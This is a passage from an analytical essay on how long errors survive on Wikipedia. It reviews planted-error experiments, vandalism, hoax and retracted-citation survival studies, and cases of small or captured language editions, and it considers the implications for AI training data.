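One possible reason is that the links weren't worth restoring. In *Re: WikiEN-l Digest*, the Wikipedia administrator Horologium (2012) describes a quick check of 19 random pages. Ten had external links, and on three of those the last link was not useful. If 30 percent of Branwen's links were equally poor, editors were right to leave out about 30 of them, but about 70 were still useful. Ten pages are too few to estimate the proportion reliably, but nearly all of the links would have to be poor for this alone to explain the result.

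A deletion is also harder to notice afterwards because a missing link leaves no gap in the text, whereas anyone who reads about Hegel can see the claim about naked chanting. Only someone who checks the edit or remembers the earlier version would know to restore the link. The chance to catch most deletions therefore ends when the edit drops out of the recent-changes feed and people's watchlists. The experiment can't separate this effect from the low importance of links, because Branwen didn't also delete facts or add useless links.

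Making the edits without an account should, if anything, have drawn attention to them. Horologium remarked that long-serving administrators have far fewer of their changes reversed than people who edit from an IP address. Editors undid Halavais's experiment in three hours by following the trail between his edits, but such a trail helps only if somebody first becomes suspicious of one of them.

### What the experiments say about the number of watchers

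Anderson reports that corrections took about twice as long in a subset of Magnus's articles that were not high-profile. No other experiment came closer to comparing busy pages with quiet ones, but the evidence is thin. The fibs about Santayana, Malcolm and Green each lasted about five hours, but one person corrected all three in a row, so they amount to a single observation. Fame didn't guarantee a quick correction either. The fibs about Russell, Descartes, Hume, Nietzsche and Kant all went uncorrected for the full 48 hours, while the one about Hempel was removed after 44 minutes.

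This makes sense if patrollers do most of the early checking. They cover the whole site, so edits to unwatched pages pass through the same feed as edits to famous ones. An article's own watchers can add to this first check, but they should matter most for errors that get past it. An experiment that stops after 48 hours would therefore be poorly suited to detecting the benefit of more watchers.

Magnus's data name every article, so someone could still use Wikipedia's public histories to count how many people had edited each one by November 2007. Current watcher counts can't replace the counts from that time. The sample is also too small. An experimenter would need nearly 100 articles of each kind, with no trail leading from one error to another, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 40 and 60 percent.

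Nobody has planted the same errors in both articles with few watchers and articles with many. Branwen's articles had a median of five watchers, whereas KQED's *Wikipedia thinks it has Facebook beat on fake news* reports that almost a thousand editors monitored the page on HIV/AIDS. Comparing Branwen's result with Magnus's doesn't fill this gap, because Branwen deleted links and Magnus invented facts.

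Results for articles on philosophers may also not apply to articles on footballers or proteins. Magnus has argued that the quality of Wikipedia's entries varies too much to treat them as one population. All these experiments also took place on the English edition. The German edition has long held new edits in a queue until an experienced editor reviews them, so a planted error would have to get past a reviewer before most readers saw it.

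### The case against planting errors

Larger experiments would provide more evidence, but there are good reasons not to run them. Wikipedia's rules treat deliberately adding false information as vandalism, even when it is a test. CommerceNet admired how fast the site recovered from Halavais's changes but called making them a terrible idea. The letter writer in Silicon Valley Watcher objected that Halavais had since become a vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which presents itself as an authority on research ethics.

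People who read the planted errors haven't agreed to take part in an experiment, and they may repeat what they read. Volunteers lose time fixing the errors. A snapshot taken before an error is fixed keeps it, and the error could then reach a training corpus.

The experiments may also distort each other's results. Anderson notes that Magnus expected more widespread testing to make editors react more harshly and even more quickly. The measured correction rate would then partly reflect editors watching for experimenters. Deleting a link does less harm than inventing a scandal, but it still makes the article worse, and it tests a different ability.

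### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG, one of the English Wikipedia's most prolific programs for undoing vandalism, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these accidental outages to study, without deceiving anyone, what happens when a single, very active watcher disappears while the rest of the community stays in place.

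The time it took to revert edits almost doubled during the outages. Other people and programs took over the work but did it far more slowly. At first they reverted a significantly smaller proportion of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up.

Two divisions of labour could explain this doubling. If ClueBot NG and the other watchers were catching the same kinds of bad edit, the program must have corrected them at about the same rate as all the others combined. Alternatively, it may have removed about half of the bad edits almost instantly and left the rest to others. Either way, counting the program as one watcher among hundreds would badly understate its importance. If the average time to correction doubled, a snapshot made during an outage would also contain about twice as many of these bad edits, which supports the second premise for vandalism of this kind.

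The slower watchers could replace ClueBot NG because they could recognise the same edits. On obvious vandalism, the program saved time and the others provided a backup. But Geiger and Halfaker could count an edit as bad only if it had been reverted, so their results leave out false statements that neither the program nor any person recognised. Magnus's two studies, one before the outages and one after, cover that kind of error. ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism within seconds, was running well before the second study, yet the results were much the same as in 2007. The program apparently does little about false statements such as the claim that Kant's friends admired his poetry.

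## How long vandalism, hoaxes and bad citations last on Wikipedia

None of the planted-error experiments involved more than 100 edits. Wikipedia's public edit histories contain far more errors, and they show when each corrected error was added and removed. Researchers have used these histories to measure how long vandalism, hoax articles and citations of retracted research lasted.

The published survival times for vandalism and hoaxes come mostly from errors that editors had already found, so the real times are longer. Citations of withdrawn research can be found before any editor notices them, because journals announce which papers they have withdrawn and anyone can look for the Wikipedia articles that still cite those papers.

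### Minutes for most vandalism, years for some

On 11 June 2009, Loren Cobb, a mathematical sociologist at the University of Colorado Denver, picked 100 articles using Wikipedia's random-article link and searched each one's history for the latest clear case of vandalism. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) reports that 75 of the articles had none. Editors had corrected the vandalism in 23 of the other 25, in a median time of four minutes. Including the two uncorrected cases raises the median to five minutes.

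A few cases lasted much longer. One took ten days to correct and another 106 days. One of the two uncorrected cases, a subtle change, dated from 23 February 2007. Cobb estimated that about 10 percent of vandalism lasts for months or years.

Cobb attributed these times to two processes. Patrollers catch blatant vandalism almost at once, and readers and editors who happen on the page find the rest. For the errors left to readers and editors, the chance of lasting longer than t seemed to be proportional to t^(−α), with α between 0.25 and 0.40. The correction rate is then α/t, so it halves whenever the error's age doubles. With α at 0.3, an error that has lasted a day has an 81 percent chance of lasting another day, and one that has lasted a year has the same chance of lasting another year.

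When α is below 1, the average of such a distribution is infinite, so Cobb called averages useless and recommended the median. The median describes the usual case better, but the number of errors in a snapshot depends on the total time that errors stay on the page, and a few long-lasting errors account for nearly all of that time. In Cobb's sample, the 20 errors corrected fastest lasted about 25 hours in total, while the subtle change from 2007 had been in place for 839 days. A copy of the 100 articles made on the day of the study would have contained the two uncorrected cases and none of the 23 corrected ones.

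Twenty-five cases are too few to measure how often vandalism lasts unusually long, and Cobb could count only recognisable vandalism. About 84 percent of it looked like adolescent fooling around. Half of the rest seemed to come from people who wanted to leave a lasting but nearly invisible mark, such as by misspelling an obscure name or moving an event to another plausible place. Cobb may well have missed other edits of this kind.

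A larger study from the University of Minnesota measured damage by page views. The Signpost's *Study examines Wikipedia authorship, vandalism repair* (2007) describes how the researchers combined edit histories with a one-month sample of every tenth request to Wikipedia's servers. They estimated that a typical view had a 0.37 percent chance of showing a damaged page. That chance had grown until about June 2006, and they attributed the change to bots that repair vandalism. Editors fixed about half of all damage by the first or second view, but 11 percent lasted for more than 100 views.

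The article on Donald Trump gets a hundred views in about three minutes, while a typical article takes more than a month. The 1 in 270 figure is an average over views, so it mainly describes busy pages. A snapshot contains each article once, however many people read it, so the proportion of damaged articles in a snapshot could be quite different.

The Minnesota researchers found "essentially no correlation between views and edits", which makes page views a poor stand-in for watchers.

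### Hoaxes that get past the first check

Some vandals invent whole articles. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. The study used whole articles because Wikipedia has no way of labelling a single false fact in an otherwise true article.

Since November 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles in a process called patrol, usually within an hour of creation. Kumar and colleagues measured a hoax's survival time from this check until somebody flagged the article as a hoax.

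| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

Patrollers caught most of the hoaxes in the first row. The 8 percent that lasted a day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year. As with Cobb's vandalism, the longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to keep lasting.

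The few long-lived hoaxes matter far more for training data than the many brief ones. About 19,100 hoaxes lasted less than an hour after patrol, for a combined total of at most 2.2 years. The 1 percent that lasted more than a year, about 210 hoaxes, add up to at least 210 years, so a snapshot is about a hundred times as likely to contain one of them as one of the 19,100. The data cover about seven years, which means about 30 of these long-lived hoaxes were on the site at any moment, a small number among millions of articles. Any hoaxes that nobody has ever found would add to that number.

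The correction rate may fall partly because some hoaxes are harder to spot. Kumar and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared hoaxes caught at patrol with 301 successful ones, which had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day. The hoaxes caught at patrol were on average 92 percent plain text, and the typical one had no links to other articles. The successful ones were 71 percent plain text and had a median of 11 links, almost the same as the 12 in genuine articles.

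Genuine articles that editors wrongly suspected of being hoaxes had a median of only three links. Patrollers therefore seem to rely heavily on whether an article looks like other Wikipedia articles, much as the editors in Magnus's experiment judged edits by their form. One elaborate hoax, about a war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for five years before somebody exposed it in 2012.

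### Why more views don't reliably expose a hoax

If every view of a hoax had the same chance of exposing it, hoaxes would last for the same number of views on average, whether those views took a day or a year. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 1,175 hoaxes that had lasted at least a week, which excludes the hoaxes that patrollers caught. The typical hoax in this group got three views a day, slightly fewer than the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days.

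Hoaxes that lasted longer had more total views, which Kumar and colleagues treated as evidence against a constant number of views. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if every hoax had three views a day and each view had the same chance of exposing it, the hoaxes that happened to last longest would also have the most views.

Their other measurement is more convincing. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation between the hoaxes' rankings by daily views and by survival time was only −0.23. A correlation of −1 would mean that a hoax with more daily views always had a shorter life, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. If every view were equally likely to expose a hoax, the correlation should be roughly −0.6, given how widely daily views varied in their data.

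Part of the gap may exist because some hoaxes are more convincing than others, and a convincing hoax can outlast a clumsy one that has fewer readers. The view counts also include automated visits, which make the comparison less reliable. Still, 375 of the hoaxes had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000, so thousands of people can open an invented article without anybody flagging it.

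Kumar and colleagues also tested how well people can recognise a hoax by reading it. They made 320 pairs, each matching one of 64 successful hoaxes with a genuine article of similar length and formatting. Ten people hired online judged each pair, picking the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ordinary readers would probably do worse, because nobody tells them that one of two articles is false.

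Some hoaxes were much harder to spot than others. Judges identified "Mama Mo Yeah" as a hoax 96 percent of the time but "TV5 (Malaysia)" only 33 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding more judges of the same kind would make a majority vote on TV5 less accurate, since a majority of three independent judges would be right only 26 percent of the time. On Wikipedia, one reader can be enough to expose a hoax, but only if that reader becomes suspicious and looks the subject up.

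A program did better, choosing correctly in 86 percent of the pairs, because it used the creator's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject in other articles and the links among related articles. When Kumar and colleagues restricted it to an article's appearance, it was right 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. They also ran the program on Wikipedia's full history, and it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. An editor confirmed that the article was a hoax and deleted it after it had been up for 6 years and 11 months.

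### Citations of retracted papers

A journal can retract, or formally withdraw, a paper that it finds contains serious errors or misconduct. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations to 833 retracted papers on 900 pages of the English edition. For 845 of these citations, the article gave readers no warning when the citation first appeared. Editors added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 after it.

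The researchers left out 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. For the other 762, they measured the time from when the paper was both retracted and cited to when an editor removed the citation or put a visible warning in the article's text. A note in the reference list alone didn't count, because many readers never look there.

By 24 October 2024 editors had corrected 484 of the citations, and 278 remained uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (about 3.7 years), counting uncorrected citations as lasting at least until that date. The longest-lasting citation had gone uncorrected for almost 17 years. Medians ranged from 228 days for the physical sciences to 2,720 for the life sciences, with the health sciences at 1,846.

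The overall median is almost half a million times Cobb's four minutes for vandalism. Patrollers check edits, and a retraction usually involves no edit to the article that cites the paper. Somebody who rereads the article carefully will see nothing wrong unless they also check whether the paper has been retracted.

Not all of these citations are factual errors. A journal may retract a paper for plagiarism even though its results are correct, and a sentence in Wikipedia may be true even if its source is not. But these data have a great advantage over records of vandalism because the list of retractions comes from outside Wikipedia and so includes cases that no editor has noticed.

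To see which features went with faster correction, Shi and colleagues used a Cox model, the standard tool for this kind of question. In simplified form, it gives the correction rate of a citation at time t as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate, which can rise or fall with time and differs between scientific fields. Each x is a feature of the paper or page, and each β measures how strongly that feature is associated with the rate. Raising x by one multiplies the rate by exp(β), called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means correction is twice as likely at any moment, and a ratio below 1 means it is slower.

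| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RetractionBot has flagged the citation | 2.34 | 1.91 to 2.86 |
| The paper is free to read | 1.68 | 1.11 to 2.55 |
| The article called the paper disputed from the start | 1.63 | 1.03 to 2.60 |
| More mentions on Twitter | 1.62 | 1.35 to 1.94 |
| More Wikipedia categories on the page | 1.27 | 1.11 to 1.45 |
| More people have edited the page | 1.05 | 0.92 to 1.21 |
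| More citations in academic papers | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

For the rows that begin with "more", the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the count.

The study uses the number of registered users, excluding bots, who had edited the page before it began timing the correction as a stand-in for oversight. The hazard ratio of 1.05 is indistinguishable from 1, so the study found no clear sign that these citations were corrected faster on pages with more editors.

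The interval also rules out a large effect. The median page had about 35 editors and the average page 152, which suggests that one standard deviation is roughly a fivefold increase in editors. In the simplest model of independent watchers, each editor adds the same amount to the correction rate, so five times as many editors should give a hazard ratio of about 5, well above the interval's upper limit of 1.21.

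Past editors are an imperfect measure of watchers, and a better count might show a stronger effect. The model also controls for the number of references and categories on a page, which may themselves reflect how well people look after it. But the result is what one would expect if almost no one who reads the page knows about the retraction, since editors who haven't heard of it will miss the error no matter how many there are.

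RetractionBot marks retracted papers in Wikipedia's reference lists. Citations were corrected at more than twice the rate once the bot had flagged them. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as flagged only from the moment the bot reached it, so the years before that didn't lower the measured correction rate for flagged citations. The bot didn't choose citations at random, so the study can't prove that the flags caused the corrections. The flags are a plausible cause, though, because editors can learn something from the flag that they couldn't learn from the article.

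The other ratios also suggest that information matters more than the size of the crowd. Volunteers can check a paper more easily if it is free to read, and discussion on Twitter may alert them to its problems. The Twitter advantage fades, from a ratio of 1.62 one day after the measured period begins to about 1.3 after 1,000 days, by the study's estimate. Papers that many other scientists had cited stayed in articles longer, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a respected source. If so, the editors are not independent watchers, because they share a belief about the source.

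Readers didn't correct what editors missed. By a rougher count based on keywords, articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. Many of those readers would not have reached the citation, let alone looked up the paper.

### Noticing a problem and fixing it

More contributors do seem to speed up repairs once somebody has pointed out a problem. Wikipedia's editors can mark an article that needs work with a banner called a cleanup template. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* (Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2025) examines 4,473 problems marked this way in the English edition. Problems with more contributors were repaired sooner after detection, whether or not those contributors had edited the article before.

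The evidence that more contributors speed up repairs is stronger for people who already knew the article. In an appendix model, Mindel and colleagues estimate that each additional contributor with earlier experience of the article was associated with about 9 percent less repair time, when no bots were editing and nobody was citing Wikipedia's policies. The estimate for newcomers was too close to zero to show an effect in either direction. Problems that stay open longer have more time to attract contributors, which would tend to make large groups look slow. The benefit of experienced contributors may therefore be larger than the estimate.

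An error's survival time is the time it takes somebody to notice it plus the time it then takes somebody to fix it. Mindel and colleagues measured only the time to fix it. For the retracted papers, noticing probably accounts for most of the delay, since an editor who knows about a retraction can remove the citation in a minute.

Suppose errors go unnoticed for an average of four years and then take another six months to be fixed. Doubling the number of people who fix flagged errors would shorten that total by about three months, while a program that flagged errors within a week would shorten it by almost four years.

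The two studies differ in other ways that could also explain their results. Shi and colleagues counted everyone who had edited a page before the measured period began, whereas Mindel and colleagues counted only people who contributed while the problem was still unresolved, and who were therefore known to be active at the time. Mindel and colleagues also dropped the articles on Barack Obama, Adolf Hitler and the Syrian civil war because their histories were too large to process, so some of the busiest pages are missing.

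The retraction data could provide a fairer test. If a large crowd helps with repairs but not with detection, the number of editors should matter more after RetractionBot has flagged a citation than before. The published model has a single coefficient for both periods, so it can't show whether this is true.

Most errors never get a banner flagging them, so repairing flagged problems faster would not fix them. In a random sample of 340,000 articles, Mindel and colleagues found that only 4,924, or 1.4 percent, had ever had a cleanup template. By comparison, Semnani and colleagues found that 3.3 percent of individual facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia.

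### Attention before a hoax appears

Attention may bring new errors as well as people to fix them. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, tested this with 83 known hoax articles. A hoax has no readers before it exists, so they measured traffic to the genuine articles that it linked to. They took the median daily traffic in the week before the hoax appeared, B, and in the week after, A, and calculated

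(B − A) / (B + A)

A positive value means readers were more interested in the topic before the hoax appeared than afterwards. Elebiary and Ciampaglia compared each hoax with the genuine articles created on the same day, which removes the effect of weekends and changes in Wikipedia's overall traffic. In 75 of the 83 cases, the hoax had a higher value than the average for those articles, and the difference averaged 0.123. For comparison, a topic that got 128 views a day before the hoax and 100 after it would have a value of about 0.12.

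This supports the idea that a burst of attention attracts people who make things up. It doesn't show how many more hoaxes a given amount of attention produces, so we can't tell from it whether the new watchers outweigh the new errors. The sample came from a public list of hoaxes that had lasted more than a month after patrol or had attracted press coverage, so it omits the thousands that patrollers caught at once. The hoaxes in the study by Kumar and colleagues also had slightly fewer daily views than genuine articles, so hoaxes don't simply gather on popular subjects.

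Politicians' pages also get more bad edits at busy times. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) followed pages on American politicians during the 2024 presidential election. At major political moments, people made more edits, and those edits were more likely to need reverting. Trump's page stood out for both the number of edits and how often they needed reverting.

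Editors responded quickly to the edits most likely to be bad, but less obvious problems could remain for long periods even on these pages. The researchers read more than 1,700 edits and found overt misinformation in only about 1 percent, mostly biased wording rather than factual mistakes. The errors that remain on closely watched pages may therefore be mainly those that people find hard to recognise or agree on. A developer who treats these pages as the most reliable could trust their dates more than their wording.

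### Whether Wikipedia is losing its watchers

The number of people who could correct Wikipedia has not kept up with its size. In October 2006, about 4,330 people made more than 100 edits and roughly ten times as many made more than five, according to statistics a reader cited in a comment under The Signpost's article on the Minnesota study. In May 2026, about 37,000 users made more than five edits on the English edition, around 15 percent fewer than in 2006 if the two figures use the same definition. The English edition had 5.3 million articles at the start of 2017, according to Mindel and colleagues, and 7.2 million in May 2026.

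AI can't be responsible for all of this. Elebiary and Ciampaglia mention a well-known peak in the community's activity, which came more than a decade before ChatGPT. Two monthly figures almost 20 years apart can't show whether the number of editors has fallen since people started getting answers from chatbots.

The evidence about readers is more direct, since the Wikimedia Foundation blames AI for a roughly 8 percent fall in human page views in 2025. If the correction rate were proportional to views, errors would now last about 9 percent longer. The immediate effect is probably smaller, because page views are only weakly linked to the detection of hoaxes.

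Losing readers could do more harm later, because editors usually start as readers. The Minnesota researchers counted how often people had viewed each word in Wikipedia and credited those views to whoever wrote it. The top 10 percent of editors by number of edits had written 86 percent of the words that people saw. A group this small can keep working for years while Wikipedia's readership shrinks, but it will eventually need replacements. AI also helps the remaining editors more, as Bayer showed by checking featured articles with ChatGPT for a month, so fewer editors could still find more errors.

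Correction times from before and after the spread of chatbots would show which effect is larger. Cobb collected a sample of 25 cases in one day, but that would be far too few for this comparison. Even in the simplest model, with a constant correction rate, detecting a 9 percent change would take more than 2,000 corrected errors from each period.

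## Case studies of Wikipedias with very few editors

Nearly all the experiments and correction records so far come from the English Wikipedia, which has tens of thousands of active editors. Wikipedia has over 300 language editions, and some of the small ones depend on a few dozen regular editors, or on one, which makes them the closest examples of a whole encyclopedia without watchers.

The Wikipedias in these case studies aren't a fair sample of small editions. They became known because something went badly wrong, while an edition that a dozen careful people maintain rarely makes the news. Other small editions may have equally serious problems that nobody has looked for. The cases can therefore show how errors last when few people are watching, but not how often small editions go wrong.

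### Scots

Scots Wikipedia opened in June 2005 and grew from 5,000 articles in November 2010 to about 55,000 in 2018. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots created nearly 23,000 articles, at least a third of the edition, and must have added most of them after 2010.

The main problem was the language. Robert McColl Millar, a professor of linguistics at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of modern Scots and its earlier forms. A reporter described the writing as English with a put-on Scottish accent. A model that learns Scots from such articles learns the wrong grammar and vocabulary, even if every fact in them is correct.

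In 2014 a writer for the magazine *Slate* remarked that Scots Wikipedia read like a transcription of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent, and one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it, believing it was a practical joke. But real Scots can look like that to an English speaker, so outsiders had little reason to suspect the grammar. The teenager's role became widely known only in August 2020, when British and American news outlets reported it.

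Scots speakers and editors from other editions then reviewed the site and deleted most of the teenager's articles. About 40,000 articles remained in 2021. Snapshots from before the clean-up still contain the deleted articles. In November 2026 the edition had 139,730 registered users and three administrators, so the number of accounts is almost useless as a count of watchers.

### Greenlandic

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (MF-W, 2025) gives this figure. In it, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee explains why the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. Most of the edition's articles were short or unintelligible.

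Much of the nonsense came from machine translation, at first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. Eurac Research's *Greenland* relays a 2025 MIT report that people who weren't fluent had filled much of the edition this way. The results included absurd claims and meaningless words. While trying to save the edition, Kenneth Wehr found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't know the language.

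This edition's one active administrator was a good watcher who had academic expertise in Greenlandic and kept deleting machine-generated text. In the simple model of correction, a watcher checks every claim at the same rate, however many claims there are, but a real person has limited time. If 30 bad articles arrive each month, and the administrator recognises all of them on sight but has time to remove only 20, the backlog grows by 120 articles a year.

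Machine translation also changes where errors arise. On the English Wikipedia, hoaxes tend to follow a rise in attention to their subject. A translation tool lets people produce articles in a language they can't read, on subjects that few speakers of that language look up. An edition can then receive many errors even though it has almost no watchers.

The committee announced its decision on 12 September 2025, citing the risk of harm to the language. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps material for possible future editions.

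### Croatian

The Croatian edition had far more editors, but its articles on some subjects were wrong for about a decade. The Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions began to develop separately from a shared Serbo-Croatian edition in 2003, and the shared edition also continued. Speakers of these varieties can understand one another. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) compares the four editions and gives their average numbers of monthly active editors since 2016. Dividing each edition's article count by its average gives a rough measure of oversight density.

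| Edition | Active editors | Articles | Articles per active editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 662,000 | 2,100 |
| Croatian | 181 | 213,000 | 1,200 |
| Bosnian | 44 | 90,000 | 2,000 |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 457,000 | 11,400 |

The Croatian edition was the best watched of the four by this measure. Yet a small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Its article on Jasenovac, a Second World War camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime, called the site a "collection and labor camp" between 2017 and 2020. The English, German, French and Spanish editions accurately called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and Holocaust deniers' much lower ones.

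*Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in The Signpost (Smallbones, 2021), reports that editors had been complaining about the site since about 2007 and that news stories had been appearing since 2010. But the administrators could undo a correction and block whoever had made it. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. The wider Wikimedia community did not ban the administrators' leader until November 2020.

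The group agreed on its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram before presenting them on the site. Its members also used sockpuppets (extra accounts one person runs while pretending to be several people) to rig administrator elections. The Signpost (2024) quotes a University of Washington summary that describes these accounts as a way to fake grassroots support. Editors called checkusers can expose sockpuppets by looking at technical data such as IP addresses. One of the group's leaders installed two friendly checkusers, one of whom later fabricated data to appear innocent.

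Fake accounts alone probably don't explain why the edition looks so well watched. Nearly 80 of the 181 active editors would have to be fake for its ratio to match the Serbian edition's. The larger problem is that genuine editors couldn't make their corrections last. If n editors each correct an error at a rate λ, but only a fraction a of corrections survive, the effective correction rate is nλa. If a is 1 percent, 181 editors are about as effective as two whose corrections all survive.

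Editors are not independent if one group controls them, and the Croatian editors were not independent on the subjects that the group cared about. On other subjects they may have been as useful as their number suggests, because the group had little reason to protect, for example, a wrong date in an article about a chemist. A developer who discarded the whole edition might therefore lose a lot of sound text, but trusting its editor count would have meant keeping the article on Jasenovac.

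### Why the Serbian edition escaped

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of both the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out why a group took control of the Croatian edition but not the Serbian one. Both had large audiences and readers who might welcome a nationalist account of history. One difference was who could gain power. An early leader of the Serbian edition described making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint others. In the Croatian edition, people gained power through personal ties to a small circle.

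The Serbian edition also had written rules for removing administrators. Voters in its elections needed an account at least three months old and some recent edits, which made sockpuppets less useful. The Croatian edition's page on administrators still had no removal process in June 2021.

Political disagreement seems to have helped too. One interviewee described the Serbian editors as split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. Kharazian and colleagues link this to *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, an earlier study in which politically mixed teams wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science than uniform teams did. This fits the prediction that people catch more errors together when they tend to miss different ones.

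These explanations come from interviews after the takeover, and two editions are too few to show which difference mattered most. The Serbian edition was also larger, partly because more people speak Serbian. The hostile atmosphere drove editors away from the Croatian edition, so the takeover was partly why it had fewer editors.

The Serbo-Croatian edition had by far the fewest editors per article, but interviewees called it the least contentious of the four. Kharazian and colleagues think it was a poor target for propaganda, because search engines favoured the national editions and few people looked for one in Serbo-Croatian. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong dates, could still have lasted longer there than in the other editions, but the study didn't measure this.

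Takeovers happen in large editions too. Kharazian and colleagues mention reports of similar arrangements in the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions, and the Japanese one is among Wikipedia's largest.

The expert whom the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned to investigate the Croatian case suggested exploring a full merger with the Serbo-Croatian edition. A merger would have people with opposed national loyalties edit the same pages. It would also be contentious. One reader commented under Smallbones's article that Croatian and Serbian are separate languages.

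### Invented Russian history in Chinese

A large Wikipedia edition can contain subjects that almost none of its editors can check. Between 2012 and 2022, a user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles for the Chinese Wikipedia about invented events in Russian history, mostly medieval. The articles described three Tatar uprisings that never happened and detailed the soil and refining methods of a fictional silver mine at Kashin, a real town.

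Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and ran at least four sockpuppets, one of which posed as a doctoral student in Russian history, so someone counting editors could have mistaken one person for five. Genuine editors also looked at the articles, and one gave Zhemao an award in early 2022. But they generally checked for proper sources and obvious plagiarism, not whether an obscure Russian book supported the text. Some of the cited books or editions didn't exist.

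Yifan, a Chinese novelist, exposed the hoax after reading about the silver mine while researching a book. Yifan compared the articles with the Russian edition, where the matching pages were much shorter or missing, and asked Russian speakers to check the references. A citation about medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mining. After Yifan published these findings in June 2022, volunteers deleted most of the articles within the month and reviewed Zhemao's changes to more than 300 pages.

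Zhemao later admitted that she was a housewife who spoke neither Russian nor English fluently, and that she had used her imagination to fill gaps in machine translations. The Chinese edition had rated her article on Soviet deportations of Chinese people "featured", and editors had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. A developer who compared editions to find errors could have mistaken those translations for independent confirmation.

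### Why small editions matter more in training

A bad article on the English Wikipedia is a tiny part of the English text online, but some languages have so little text online that Wikipedia can be a large part of it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of 30 languages, estimates that English makes up 41 percent of Common Crawl, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001 percent each.

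Suppose a language has a Wikipedia of 10,000 articles averaging 200 words, and the rest of the web supplies another 2 million words. If a third of the articles are bad, they make up a sixth of the web text in that language. The same amount of bad text would be about one word in 7,500 on the English Wikipedia alone.

Models perform worse in languages with little text, and the shortage alone could explain most of the gap even if every available sentence were correct. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then scored how well the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Languages with little text probably also have fewer people to correct it, so the effects of scarce text and bad text are hard to separate. The gap is narrowing with newer models.

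The clean-up of the Scots edition offers a way to separate the effect of the text's quality from the effect of its amount. A researcher could train one model on a snapshot from July 2020 and a second on the same snapshot without the teenager's articles, then ask Scots speakers to grade what each model writes. Removing those articles also leaves less text to learn from, so a third model would need to be trained on the snapshot with the same amount of other text removed. If the second model did better than the third, the quality of the text would matter as well as the amount.

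### Machine-translated articles that train the next translator

Machine translation can create a loop in which a tool is trained on a small Wikipedia, somebody uses the tool to write new articles there, and the next version of the tool is trained on those articles.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let m be the share of an edition's sentences that come from a translation tool, and assume that people write all the others correctly. The tool gets a share e of its sentences wrong even if it has learned from perfect text, and errors in the edition add to this in proportion k. The share of wrong sentences, x, then settles where x = m(e + kx), which gives

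x = me / (1 − mk)

If e is 10 percent, k is 0.5 and a tenth of the sentences come from the tool, 1.05 percent of the edition ends up wrong, compared with 1 percent without the loop. If nine-tenths come from the tool, the loop raises the share from 9 percent to 16 percent. Watchers who corrected half of the tool's errors before the next round of training would lower that to about 6 percent. In this model, the loop does the most harm in editions where machines write nearly everything, and correcting errors there also reduces errors in each later round of training.

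The numbers are invented, and k would be close to zero for a tool that learned mainly from other text. The Greenlandic case shows the first half of the loop, in which machine output enters Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that a later translator became worse by learning from that output.

Larger editions also receive AI translations that contain errors, but they have more people to deal with them. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors had restricted several contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. In March 2026 the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, but made an exception for translating from other editions. Somebody still has to compare those translations with the originals, and the Greenlandic edition had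 one active administrator to do such work.

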